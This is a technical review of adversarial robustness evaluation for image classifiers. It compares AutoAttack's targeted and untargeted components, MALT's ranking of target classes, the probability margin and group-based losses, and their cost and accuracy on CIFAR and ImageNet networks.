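| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.56% | 44.29% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.08% | 53.18% | 53.08% |
| 106-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 59.86% | 56.92% | 56.03% |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 69.36% | 38.57% | 36.45% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.40% | 88.43% | 88.50% |

Using only cross-entropy would have overestimated the robust accuracy of Zhang and Xu's network by 33 points, but that of the Mądry network by only half a point. Targeted attacks account for little of the larger gap. The first version of AutoAttack had already closed most of it, mainly because untargeted FAB reduced accuracy to 40.60%. FAB chooses again at every step which class to approach, so it may have gained some of the benefit of targeted attacks without being given a target. The switch to targeted attacks then lowered the estimate by another 2.1 points.

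The revised AutoAttack gives a lower accuracy on 24 of the 27 CIFAR-10 networks that appear in both editions, a higher one on two and the same on one. On MNIST it gives no improvement, with the same accuracy as before on three of the six networks and an accuracy five to seven images higher on the other three. The revision had removed restarts, so this fits the 2019 results, in which restarts mattered more than targets on the larger MNIST networks.

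AutoAttack also matched the combined attack of Gowal and colleagues, which added untargeted runs to MultiTargeted. The combined attack had left 44.03% accuracy on the Mądry network and 53.07% on the TRADES network, each within one image of AutoAttack's result. It took 400,000 passes for every image that resisted it, about 41 times as many as AutoAttack needs. The 106-layer network was the only one on which the first version of AutoAttack did worse than the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of a PGD variant. The version with targets did better than that evaluation.

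On the datasets with more classes, using nine targets still lowered measured accuracy. A CIFAR-100 network by Hendrycks and colleagues had 32.83% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 28.42% under the revised AutoAttack. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, accuracy for a network by Engstrom and colleagues fell from 30.9% to 27.6% between the same two attacks. FAB-T and Square Attack may account for some of these drops. The figures also don't measure how many errors lay in the classes AutoAttack never targeted.

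AutoAttack isn't the strongest attack on every network, even when it tries all the classes. It reduced the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network to 40.22%, but untargeted APGD with the margin loss and five restarts reduced it to 40.0%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses.

### What the evaluation costs

Melamed and colleagues count the passes that AutoAttack needs for an image that survives all four attacks.

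| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE, one untargeted run | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD-T, nine targets | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T, nine targets | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

FAB-T uses two forward passes and one backward pass per step, plus three forward passes for each target. Square Attack makes up more than half of the total. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack includes it for networks whose gradients are useless. On a defense by Xiao and colleagues with a discontinuous activation function, the first AutoAttack's untargeted APGD left accuracy above 31% with either loss and FAB found no errors, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

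Most images do not go through every attack. The standard evaluation runs the attacks in order of increasing computation and drops each image once an attack causes a misclassification. On the Mądry network, about 8,710 of the 10,000 test images are classified correctly before any attack and go to APGD-CE. Roughly 4,460 are still classified correctly after it and go to APGD-T, and just over 4,400 remain at the end. This takes about 44 million passes, compared with 97 million if every attack ran on every image. The three later attacks account for about 42 million of these passes and lower the accuracy by only half a percentage point, whereas on Zhang and Xu's network they lower it by more than 30 points.

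The time saved is greatest for weak defenses, because most images drop out after the first 200 passes. A robust network takes the longest to evaluate. APGD-T saves time in the same way, since it skips the other eight targets for any image misclassified on the first.

Dropping images early doesn't make it practical to attack every class on ImageNet. Suppose 3,000 images survive APGD-CE and none of them fails later. With 100 steps per target, nine targets take

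$$3{,}000 \times 9 \times 100 = 2.7 \text{ million}$$

gradient steps, while all 999 wrong classes take about 300 million. Later work has tried to keep the cost down by choosing the nine classes better, as MALT does, or by getting similar strength from a single untargeted search.

### Shortened and loosely described versions

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often describe AutoAttack as it was before the August revision. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) all list its components as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack, without mentioning targets. The official documentation may be part of the reason, because it opens with the same list and gives the targeted versions only further down.

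The first of these papers specifies the default standard version and the second used the official code, so both probably ran the targeted attacks. *DeepProv* (2025) contains the opposite mistake. Its DLR formula "for targeted attacks" is the untargeted form, because the numerator compares the true class with the highest wrong logit.

Other papers shorten the evaluation. In *AGFT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, "AutoAttack" means only APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. If the DLR attack was untargeted, the evaluation included no targeted attacks. Omitting them might raise measured robust accuracy by less than a point or two on an ordinary adversarially trained network, but Zhang and Xu's network kept 49% accuracy under untargeted APGD-DLR and only 36% under the full AutoAttack.

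*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses only APGD-CE as its stronger attack because switching to DLR made little difference. That is a fair reason to leave out another untargeted loss, but it doesn't show what targeted runs would have found. The paper proposes stopping a PGD run once it begins to repeat itself. This is compatible with AutoAttack, and the paper recommends running the faster PGD first so that the slower attacks have fewer images left to test.

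Using fewer images saves time without weakening the attack, but it makes the result less precise. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) names all the components correctly and runs them on 1,024 validation images. For a network with 50% robust accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is larger than any change the August revision made to the CIFAR-10 results. Comparisons between networks are more reliable than this margin suggests if they use the same images.

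In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) estimates how much a shortened protocol raises measured accuracy. Wang proposes a classifier that compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class, and tests it on several leading robust networks. The evaluation leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. The accuracies, including those of the unmodified networks, are about 0.5% higher than on RobustBench because some borderline images survive the shorter attack.

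Wang argues that the comparisons still hold because every network was attacked with the same settings. The argument assumes that the shorter attack misses about as many errors on the new classifier as on the old one. This assumption matters little for the largest improvement on CIFAR, 5.6 points. It matters more for the smallest, 0.4 points, which is less than the error Wang attributes to the shorter attack.

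## Choosing which classes to attack, 2020 to 2024

AutoAttack targets only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, the ones with the highest logits. These may not be the easiest targets, because the gap between a wrong class's logit and the true class's shrinks much faster for some classes than for others as the image changes.

### How reliable the logit ranking is

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, checked the ranking by comparing attacks on the top three or five classes with attacks on all of them. Their attack targets one wrong class at a time, starting with the one that has the highest probability on the clean image, and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. It uses the logit difference as its loss and APGD's adjustable step size. The table gives the results for adversarially trained networks.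 SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Wrong classes | Errors found, top 3 | Errors found, top 5 | Time, top 3 | Time, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 99.13% | 99.78% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| SVHN | 9 | 98.78% | 99.67% | 33.3% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 99.49% | 99.82% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

All the percentages are relative to an attack that targets every class. On CIFAR-100, attacking five of the 99 possible target classes finds almost all the errors that attacking all 99 does, in a twentieth of the time.

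The errors missed by attacking fewer classes still matter when the differences between attacks are small. On one CIFAR-10 network, attacking three target classes left 46.69% accuracy and attacking nine left 46.21%. That half-point difference is as much as AutoAttack's last three attacks together contributed on the Mądry network. Attacking only the top five classes on CIFAR-100 misses fewer errors. If the full attack breaks about 77% of the images, as it did in a related test by Gao and colleagues, the five-class attack misses about 14 images in 10,000.

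A black-box experiment on ImageNet also supports the ranking. *Opportunistic Target Selection* reports that Square Attack with cross-entropy broke 81% of images on an ordinary network without a target, but only 53% with a random one. The success rate was 96% both when the attack targeted the wrong class that the network scored highest on the clean image and when it waited to see which class took the lead during the attack.

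So the classes with the highest logits are usually good targets. On some images, though, an attack can't reach any of those classes but can reach one with a lower logit. Finding that class without attacking hundreds of others requires an estimate of how quickly each class's logit can catch up with the correct class's logit as the image is perturbed.

### The distance to each boundary

For a linear classifier, DeepFool's distance formula gives the answer exactly. Let $\Delta_i = z_y - z_i$ be the gap by which wrong class $i$ trails the true class on the clean image, so that every gap is positive, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit difference $z_i - z_y$. A perturbation $\delta$ shrinks the gap by $g_i \cdot \delta$. For a given Euclidean length, this product is largest when $\delta$ points along $g_i$, so closing the gap takes a length of at least

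$$d_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\|g_i\|_2}.$$

The best target is the class with the smallest ratio. In the three-class example, that is class 2, with a ratio of 0.975, compared with 2 for class 1.

DeepFool recomputes these distances at every step. MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) computes them once, on the clean image, and uses them to choose targets for a separate attack. Melamed and colleagues introduced MALT in 2024 and proved the formula for linear classifiers, but the signs in their lemma are confusing. They write the numerator as the wrong class's logit minus the predicted class's, which is negative for every wrong class, and then choose the smallest ratio. Taken literally, this rule picks the most distant class. In the three-class example, the ratios would be −2 for class 1 and −0.975 for the other wrong class, so the rule would pick class 1, which the attacker can't reach. The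 perturbation in the lemma also has the wrong sign and would double the gap instead of closing it.

Using positive gaps fixes both problems. The attack's pseudocode keeps the negative scores but selects the "top" classes to attack, which is the right order if "top" means the highest scores.

### The norm for an $\ell_\infty$ budget

The formula above measures Euclidean distance, but all the published tests of MALT by Melamed and colleagues use $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Since an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker reduce a linear classifier's gap by at most $\epsilon \|g_i\|_1$, the distance that matters is then

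$$d_i^{\infty} = \frac{\Delta_i}{\|g_i\|_1},$$

where $\|g_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a linear classifier, the attacker can reach class $i$ exactly when this distance is within the budget (if no pixel is too close to black or white to move that far).

The two norms can rank classes differently. Suppose an image has four pixels and two wrong classes, each trailing by 1.

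| Class | Gradient of the logit difference | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The $\ell_2$ ranking puts class A first, but an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 can reach only class B, because every pixel can add a little to class B's score, while class A's score depends on a single pixel.

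The lemma is about the $\ell_2$ norm, but the pseudocode doesn't specify a norm. Melamed and colleagues don't compare the two rankings, so it is unclear how much the choice matters. If the gradients for different classes are spread over the pixels to a similar degree, the $\ell_1$ norm is roughly a fixed multiple of the $\ell_2$ norm and the rankings nearly agree.

### What MALT found

For each image, MALT takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, scores each one, and runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss toward the nine that look closest. It stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. The candidates cover every wrong class on CIFAR-100 and about a tenth of them on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets would be the same as AutoAttack's, in a different order.

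Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine robust networks listed on RobustBench, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each row below starts with the name of a lead researcher behind the network, followed by its architecture. The "extra errors" column gives the difference in accuracy as a number of images, out of 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra errors | Speed-up |
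|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Wang, WRN-28-10 | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.4× |
| Wang, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.9× |
| Cui, WRN-28-10 | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.4× |
| Gowal, WRN-70-16 | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.4× |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Liu, Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2× |
| Liu, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2× |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-L | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9× |
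| Liu, Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0× |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-B | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0× |

MALT did at least as well as AutoAttack on every network, and Melamed and colleagues report that it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. But its largest gain was 0.07 percentage points. Across the five ImageNet networks, MALT found a total of ten errors that AutoAttack missed.

Some of those errors lie well outside AutoAttack's nine targets, the wrong classes with the highest logits, even if this is rare. On two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. APGD targeting the class with the highest wrong logit also failed on both.

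The CIFAR-100 comparison is less even than the ImageNet one. Random variation between APGD runs affected the CIFAR-100 results, so Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each network and compared the best result with the AutoAttack accuracy listed on RobustBench. Five MALT runs take up to 9,500 passes for an image that survives, about as many as one run of AutoAttack. They say they counted only extra errors in classes outside the top nine logits, so repeated attempts at AutoAttack's own targets shouldn't explain the gains, but repetition still gave MALT more chances to reach the other classes.

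Differences this small can also arise without a better ranking of classes. Gao and colleagues ran the long version of their attack, with 100 steps toward each of the nine wrong classes, on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their attack and the targeted AutoAttack both tried every wrong class, yet theirs left accuracy 0 to 0.07 points lower, the same range as MALT's gains.

### What the ranking itself contributes

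Melamed and colleagues separated the effect of the ranking from the other differences between MALT and AutoAttack by running APGD toward the nine highest logits on the Swin-L network, without the rest of AutoAttack. They also tried MALT's targets with two other searches, APGD on cross-entropy and targeted FAB.

| Attack on Swin-L | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| MALT's targets, APGD with DLR | 59.84% |
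| Full AutoAttack | 59.90% |
| Nine highest logits, APGD with DLR | 59.94% |
| MALT's targets, APGD with cross-entropy | 60.52% |
| MALT's targets, FAB | 60.64% |

Changing the ranking of target classes gained 0.10 percentage points, or five images in 5,000. Changing the loss had a much larger effect. With MALT's targets, cross-entropy left 34 more images correctly classified than DLR did.

DLR may not be the best loss for this purpose either. Gao and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with a fixed step size toward each class on CIFAR-10. The plain logit difference broke 5,219 images and targeted DLR broke 5,078, only two of which the logit difference missed. The gap might shrink with APGD's 100 steps, but it is many times larger than any gain from ranking.

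On Swin-L, Melamed and colleagues also tried scoring up to 1,000 candidate classes instead of 100. Accuracy stayed at 59.84%, while the number of backward passes per surviving image nearly doubled. This suggests that 100 candidates are enough for this way of scoring them. The attack still targeted only nine classes, so the result doesn't show how many more errors attacks on the other classes would find. Measuring that would require an attack on all 999 incorrect classes.

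### Where the fivefold speed-up comes from

MALT computes one gradient for each of its 100 candidates and then runs APGD toward nine targets, with 100 forward and 100 backward passes each:

$$100 + 9 \times 200 = 1{,}900 \text{ passes}.$$

The full AutoAttack takes 9,727 passes for an image that survives, 5.1 times as many. The measured speed-up is close to this ratio on ImageNet but lower on CIFAR-100, because more images there fail early and never reach AutoAttack's slowest attacks.

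AutoAttack's APGD-T needs only 1,800 passes, so MALT is slightly slower than the targeted attack it modifies. Its saving over the full AutoAttack comes from leaving out APGD-CE, FAB-T and Square Attack. An evaluator who kept the ordinary logit ranking and ran only APGD-T would save slightly more, but on Swin-L they would have missed two of the errors that the full AutoAttack found.

A better ranking can save time on vulnerable images, because the attack stops at its first success. On Swin-L, a larger share of the successes came on the first target with MALT's order than with the logit order. But scoring the candidates takes half as many passes as one APGD run, and every image that survives needs all nine runs with either order. Melamed and colleagues timed MALT only against the full AutoAttack, so their measurements don't show whether the better order saves more time than the scoring takes.

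Leaving out the other attacks is reasonable on networks like these, since adding attacks sometimes barely raises the success rate. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses AutoAttack+ to evaluate a network trained to have small input gradients. The extra untargeted attacks in AutoAttack+ raised the success rate by 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation.

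The same shortcut would be risky on an unfamiliar defense. MALT uses gradients both to rank the classes and to search toward them, so both steps could fail against a defense that masks its gradients. On the network with a discontinuous activation function, only Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had found most of the errors. Someone testing a new kind of defense therefore needs a gradient-free attack more than a better list of targets.

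### How linear the network needs to be

A neural network's gradients change as the image changes, so a distance computed from the gradients at the clean image is only an estimate. Melamed and colleagues argue that the estimate is good enough because robust networks are almost linear at the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, a scale they call mesoscopic. Much closer to the image, a network built from ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise) is exactly linear because no unit switches on or off. Much farther away, it is highly nonlinear.

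To measure the departure from linearity, they use the relative change in the gradient:

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x_0) - \nabla N(x_0 + v)\|}{\|\nabla N(x_0)\|}.$$

Here $N$ is the network's output, $x_0$ is the clean image and $v$ is a step away from it. A linear function has $\alpha = 0$.

Suppose that, for every wrong class, the gradient of the logit difference changes by at most a fraction $\alpha$ within the region the attack explores. An attacker who moves along the original gradient then closes the gap at no less than $1 - \alpha$ times the expected rate, and no direction closes it at more than $1 + \alpha$ times that rate. The true $\ell_2$ distance therefore satisfies

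$$\frac{d_i}{1+\alpha} \;\le\; \text{true distance} \;\le\; \frac{d_i}{1-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a class is certain to be farther away than another when its estimated distance is at least 1.23 times as large. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the estimate must be more than three times as large. MALT needs only a rough order because it tries nine classes, but many classes may have similar scores near ninth place.

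#### The two-layer theorem

Melamed and colleagues prove near-linearity for a two-layer network with one output. They assume that the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, and they consider perturbations perpendicular to it. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the vector's component perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. The first layer therefore applies random weights to these perturbations.

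Let $n$ be the number of inputs, $r$ the dimension of the subspace, $m$ the number of neurons and $R$ the greatest length of the perturbation. $S$ limits how quickly the slope of the activation function can change. With probability at least $1-q$, the part of the gradient outside the subspace changes by at most

$$20SR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/q)}{n-r}} + \frac{\log(1/q)}{m}\right).$$

A second theorem shows that this part of the gradient has a length of at least

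$$\beta \sqrt{1 - 2\sqrt{\log(1/q)/n}},$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest slope of the activation function. If the network is wide and $R$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n-r}$, the change becomes negligible relative to the gradient as the number of inputs increases.

An ordinary $\ell_\infty$ budget does not meet that condition. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 inputs and a budget of 4/255, the length is about 6.1. With $S$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, 100,000 neurons and $q = 0.01$, the theorems' bound on the change in the gradient is about 1.3 times the gradient's own length, even if the subspace is very small, so it guarantees nothing about the ranking. The actual change may be far smaller, since the constant of 20 could be loose.

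The theorem also excludes ReLU because it requires a smooth activation function whose slope is never zero. A network with one output has no list of wrong classes to rank, though the same argument might extend to each logit difference in a network with several outputs.

#### Measurements on trained networks

The measurements are more relevant to MALT because they use the networks it attacks. Melamed and colleagues moved each test image in 100 equal steps toward the edge of the budget and computed $\alpha$ along the way. They used one CIFAR-100 network and, for ImageNet, Swin-L. $\alpha$ stayed very small in random directions, but in the direction of the gradient it grew as small changes accumulated and varied widely between images.

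The step along the gradient may understate the effect of an attack. Melamed and colleagues scaled the gradient so that its largest entry equaled the budget, which changes most pixels by less than the budget. An $\ell_\infty$ attack usually changes many pixels by the full budget, so it moves the input farther.

The average $\alpha$ was nearly the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many inputs. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign of near-linearity, since their definition requires $\alpha$ to shrink, or at least not grow, as the number of inputs increases. However, the ImageNet budget was half as large per pixel and the two networks had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

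Melamed and colleagues also plotted how the logits changed between a clean image and an adversarial example, alongside the straight lines predicted from the gradients at the clean image. The curves were close to the lines in their examples, except for the photograph that MALT broke with the 52nd-ranked class, where the logits were visibly less linear. They conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, the linear estimate is least accurate on the images that a better ranking is supposed to help break, although it was accurate enough to break this one.

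### Letting a search choose the formulation

MALT always runs targeted searches and changes only the targets. In 2021, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao, Bielik and colleagues, had introduced Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that also chooses automatically between targeted and untargeted losses. It builds a sequence of three attacks for each defense. It first removes or approximates any parts of the network that block gradients. To choose each attack, it then tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats.

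The loss can be untargeted, targeted at the top $n$ classes, or a targeted loss minus an untargeted one. With cross-entropy, this combined form reduces to the logit difference, because the softmax denominators cancel:

$$\log p_t - \log p_y = z_t - z_y.$$

No formulation was best for all 24 defenses. The first attack in the chosen sequence was untargeted for 12 of them, targeted for eight and combined for four. On the five strongest adversarially trained networks, which came from RobustBench, four of the five first attacks used a target. These networks' accuracy under the chosen attacks differed from their accuracy under AutoAttack by only −0.08 to +0.02 points. Several attacks probably perform almost equally well on such networks, so the tool's choice is weak evidence that targets are better.

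The large gains came from other defenses. On ten of the 24, the tool found errors on an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images, and in eight of those its first attack was untargeted. Yao and colleagues attribute many of these gains to changes that have little to do with targets. Against one defense, for instance, most of a ten-point drop in accuracy came from removing a layer that obscured the gradients. Against another, which is designed to detect adversarial images, untargeted FAB lowered accuracy from 6.2% to 3.0%. The untargeted form may have helped here, since AutoAttack had run FAB only with targets.

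Yao and colleagues tested the value of choosing a loss by rerunning the search on the first nine defenses without that choice. The search score fell by 3% on average. The test removed targeted losses along with other alternatives, so it doesn't show how much the targets contributed.

The search also takes time. On the strongest RobustBench network, the discovered attack ran in 226 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack, but finding it took another 761 minutes. With search time included, the tool was slower than AutoAttack on all five of those networks.

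## Seeking targeted strength from one search, 2022 to 2026

AutoAttack and MALT both run nine targeted searches on every image where none of them succeeds. One untargeted search with the same number of steps takes about a ninth of the computation. From 2022 to 2026, several groups tried to make that single search almost as strong as the nine, mostly by changing its loss.

The losses differ in how they weigh the gradients of the logit differences, $g_i = \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$. With the margin loss or cross-entropy, a class whose logit starts far below the top logits has little or no influence on the search, even if it is the only wrong class that an allowed perturbation can reach.

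### Aiming at a group of classes

One set of new losses came from work on a different problem. In *Group-based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) argue that for some threats neither the untargeted nor the targeted score measures the risk. Suppose an attacker alters speed-limit signs to make self-driving cars brake suddenly. If a car reads a 120 km/h sign as 100, the attacker gains nothing, but an untargeted attack would count this as a success. The attacker succeeds if the car reads the sign as any of seven others: the three that order an immediate stop and the limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60. A targeted attack toward the stop sign would count six of these as failures.

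Under group-based robustness, an attack succeeds if the model predicts any class in a group that would serve the attacker. With a perfect search on the same images, the score would lie between robustness to untargeted attacks and robustness to attacks targeting any single class in the group. Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several traffic-sign networks, changing only the random initial weights, and found mostly weak correlations between this score and the usual ones. Copies of the same network tend to have similar scores, though, and that alone weakens correlations. Their definition also covers attacks that need several images at once, such as one in which each burglar in a gang must pass for a different bank employee.

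The exhaustive way to measure the score is to run a targeted search for every class in the group. For these searches Lin and colleagues use the minimal-difference loss, which members of the same group had introduced in 2022. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is

$$L_{\text{MD}} = \sum_{i \neq t} \max(0,\; z_i - z_t).$$

The search minimizes this loss, which reaches zero when the target $t$ has the highest logit. Only classes with higher logits than the target contribute. If there are three such classes, a step lowers each of their logits with a weight of 1 and raises the target's with a weight of 3. The loss is better suited to an attacker who needs one particular answer than to an evaluator who counts any error.

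To replace the exhaustive method with one search, Lin and colleagues adapted the loss to a whole group $T$ in two ways. MDMAX compares the classes outside the group with whichever class inside it has the highest logit. MDMUL keeps a separate sum for each class in the group and adds their logarithms:

$$L_{\text{MDMUL}} = \sum_{t \in T} \log \sum_{i \notin T} \max(0,\; z_i - z_t).$$

Adding the logarithms of the sums is equivalent to multiplying the sums, so the loss falls to minus infinity as soon as any one class in the group scores higher than every class outside it.

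On ImageNet, with groups of 10 to 50 classes, a single search with these losses succeeded 0.62 to 1.15 times as often as the exhaustive method and at least seven times as often as a search toward one random class in the group. On a dataset of faces, the ratio to the exhaustive method fell as low as 0.30, so the description of the losses as "comparable or slightly lower" is generous. With 50 targets and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the exhaustive method took 281 seconds on ten ImageNet images, while a single search took between 5 and 6 seconds with either loss. In a test that attacked images one at a time, stopping the exhaustive method at its first success only cut its average time from 189 seconds to 148, compared with about 4 for a single search.

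An ordinary untargeted attack is the special case in which the group contains every wrong class. MDMAX then becomes the margin loss and stalls in the same places. MDMUL becomes a different loss, the sum of $\log(z_y - z_i)$ over the wrong classes, and a step follows

$$\sum_{i \neq y} \frac{g_i}{z_y - z_i}.$$

Each class now has a weight inversely proportional to the gap it has to close. On the clean image in the three-class example, dividing each class's slope by its gap gives a combined slope of

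$$\frac{0.5}{1} - \frac{8}{7.8} \approx -0.53,$$

so the search moves left, toward the error that the margin and cross-entropy both miss. About 76% of random starts lead to it, compared with 26% for cross-entropy and 10% for the margin. Rescaling the logits makes no difference.

This is still a compromise between classes. Three copies of class 1 would have a combined slope of 1.5 and would again send the search the wrong way. Lin and colleagues tested MDMUL on groups of 3 to 50 classes but did not test it as an ordinary untargeted loss, so its value for measuring robust accuracy is unknown.

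### A margin between probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, keep the leading wrong class $m$ but measure its margin in probabilities. (This is a different group from the one behind the feature-denoising networks.) Their loss is

$$L_{\text{PM}} = p_m - p_y,$$

which, like the ordinary margin, is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two others, the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy and that of targeted cross-entropy toward class $m$. Rearranging the terms gives

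$$\nabla_x L_{\text{PM}} = p_m \, g_m + (p_y - p_m)\, \nabla_x L_{\text{CE}}.$$

While the true class is well ahead, the cross-entropy term has a large weight and the other wrong classes help set the direction. As class $m$ catches up, $p_y - p_m$ shrinks to zero and the attack becomes a margin search. The loss doesn't prevent stalls. In the three-class example, about 20% of random starts lead to the error, between the figures for the margin and for cross-entropy.

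The full probability margin attack, PMA, takes 100 steps. For the first 25 it uses only one of the loss's two terms, either $p_m$ or $-p_y$, alternating from one restart to the next, and then it uses the whole loss. The main tests used a single run, which begins with $-p_y$ if the restarts are numbered as in the pseudocode. With sign steps, lowering $p_y$ is the same as raising cross-entropy, so this version of PMA takes 25 steps on cross-entropy and 75 on the probability margin. Dividing the 100 steps among several restarts made the attack weaker. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 67.72% after one 100-step run and 68.18% after five shorter ones.

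Xie and colleagues tested the attack on 29 networks from RobustBench, 11 of them trained on ImageNet. The table shows three of the 29. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the first number after it is the number of layers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.19% | 44.09% | 56.96% |
| APGD, DLR | 68.17% | 39.60% | 56.65% |
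| APGD, probability margin | 68.00% | 39.34% | 54.91% |
| PMA | 67.33% | 38.92% | 54.41% |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% | 38.79% | 54.30% |
| PMA and APGD-T together | 67.20% | 38.77% | 54.24% |

On ImageNet, most of the improvement over DLR comes from the new loss. On the CIFAR networks, more of it comes from the rest of PMA, which differs from APGD in its two stages and step sizes.

Across the 29 networks, accuracy under PMA was never more than 0.37 points above accuracy under AutoAttack. On Swin-B, PMA took 718 seconds to attack 10,000 images, while AutoAttack took 22,328. Xie and colleagues wanted to evaluate networks on a million captioned web images, which they estimated would take AutoAttack several months. The images have no ImageNet labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's own prediction. On a sample of 10,000, PMA's results were within 0.8 points of AutoAttack's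 on all five networks tested, while those of PGD with cross-entropy were 3 to 13 points too high.

Targeted attacks still found errors that PMA missed. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with each of 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks, and the best addition was always a form of APGD-T, which lowered accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points. APGD-T had an advantage over the untargeted attacks because it takes nine runs rather than one. PMA and APGD-T together gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, in about a quarter of the time.

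Like cross-entropy, PMA can't move if the wrong classes' probabilities all round to zero, because every term in its gradient contains one of them.

### Rounding errors in targeted and untargeted runs

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) work out when cross-entropy has this problem. They analyze targeted and untargeted attacks separately, before and after each succeeds.

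Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the part of the gradient that raises the runner-up against the true class has a weight of $1 - p_y$, which approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the true class. In a targeted attack that hasn't yet reached class $t$, the corresponding weight is the leading class's probability minus $p_t$, which is close to 1 when the network is certain. Targeted cross-entropy therefore still has a usable gradient when the network is nearly certain of the true class, while untargeted cross-entropy does not. After the attack succeeds, the reverse is true, but by then the evaluation has already recorded the error.

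Some of the benefit of adding targets to a cross-entropy attack may therefore be numerical, and a search on the logits wouldn't show that part.

To fix this, Yu and colleagues rescale the logits at each step so that the gap between the two highest has a chosen size. An earlier version, MIFPE, sets the gap to 1, while the new version, T-MIFPE, calculates it from the current logits. An untargeted attack that hasn't succeeded has a best gap size, because a large gap makes the wrong classes' probabilities vanish and a small one shrinks the whole gradient. For a targeted attack that hasn't reached its target, a larger gap is always better until the target's own probability rounds to zero.

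The experiments cover only untargeted attacks, so they don't test the targeted half of the analysis. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, where rounding errors stop the cross-entropy attack from working, T-MIFPE lowered the measured accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%, about the same as the plain margin loss (40.07%).

Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the gains on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the TRADES network, cross-entropy left 55.21% robust accuracy, the margin 53.94% and T-MIFPE 53.27%, compared with AutoAttack's 53.08%. Cross-entropy had a usable gradient there, and sign steps tolerate small errors. Rescaling also changes the direction of the search, which may matter more. As the runner-up approaches the true class, keeping their gap fixed means multiplying all the logits by a growing factor. This pushes the remaining classes further behind and reduces their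 weight in the gradient, so the search gradually shifts from cross-entropy to the margin, much as it does with the probability margin. MIFPE, which fixes the gap at 1, also left 53.27%.

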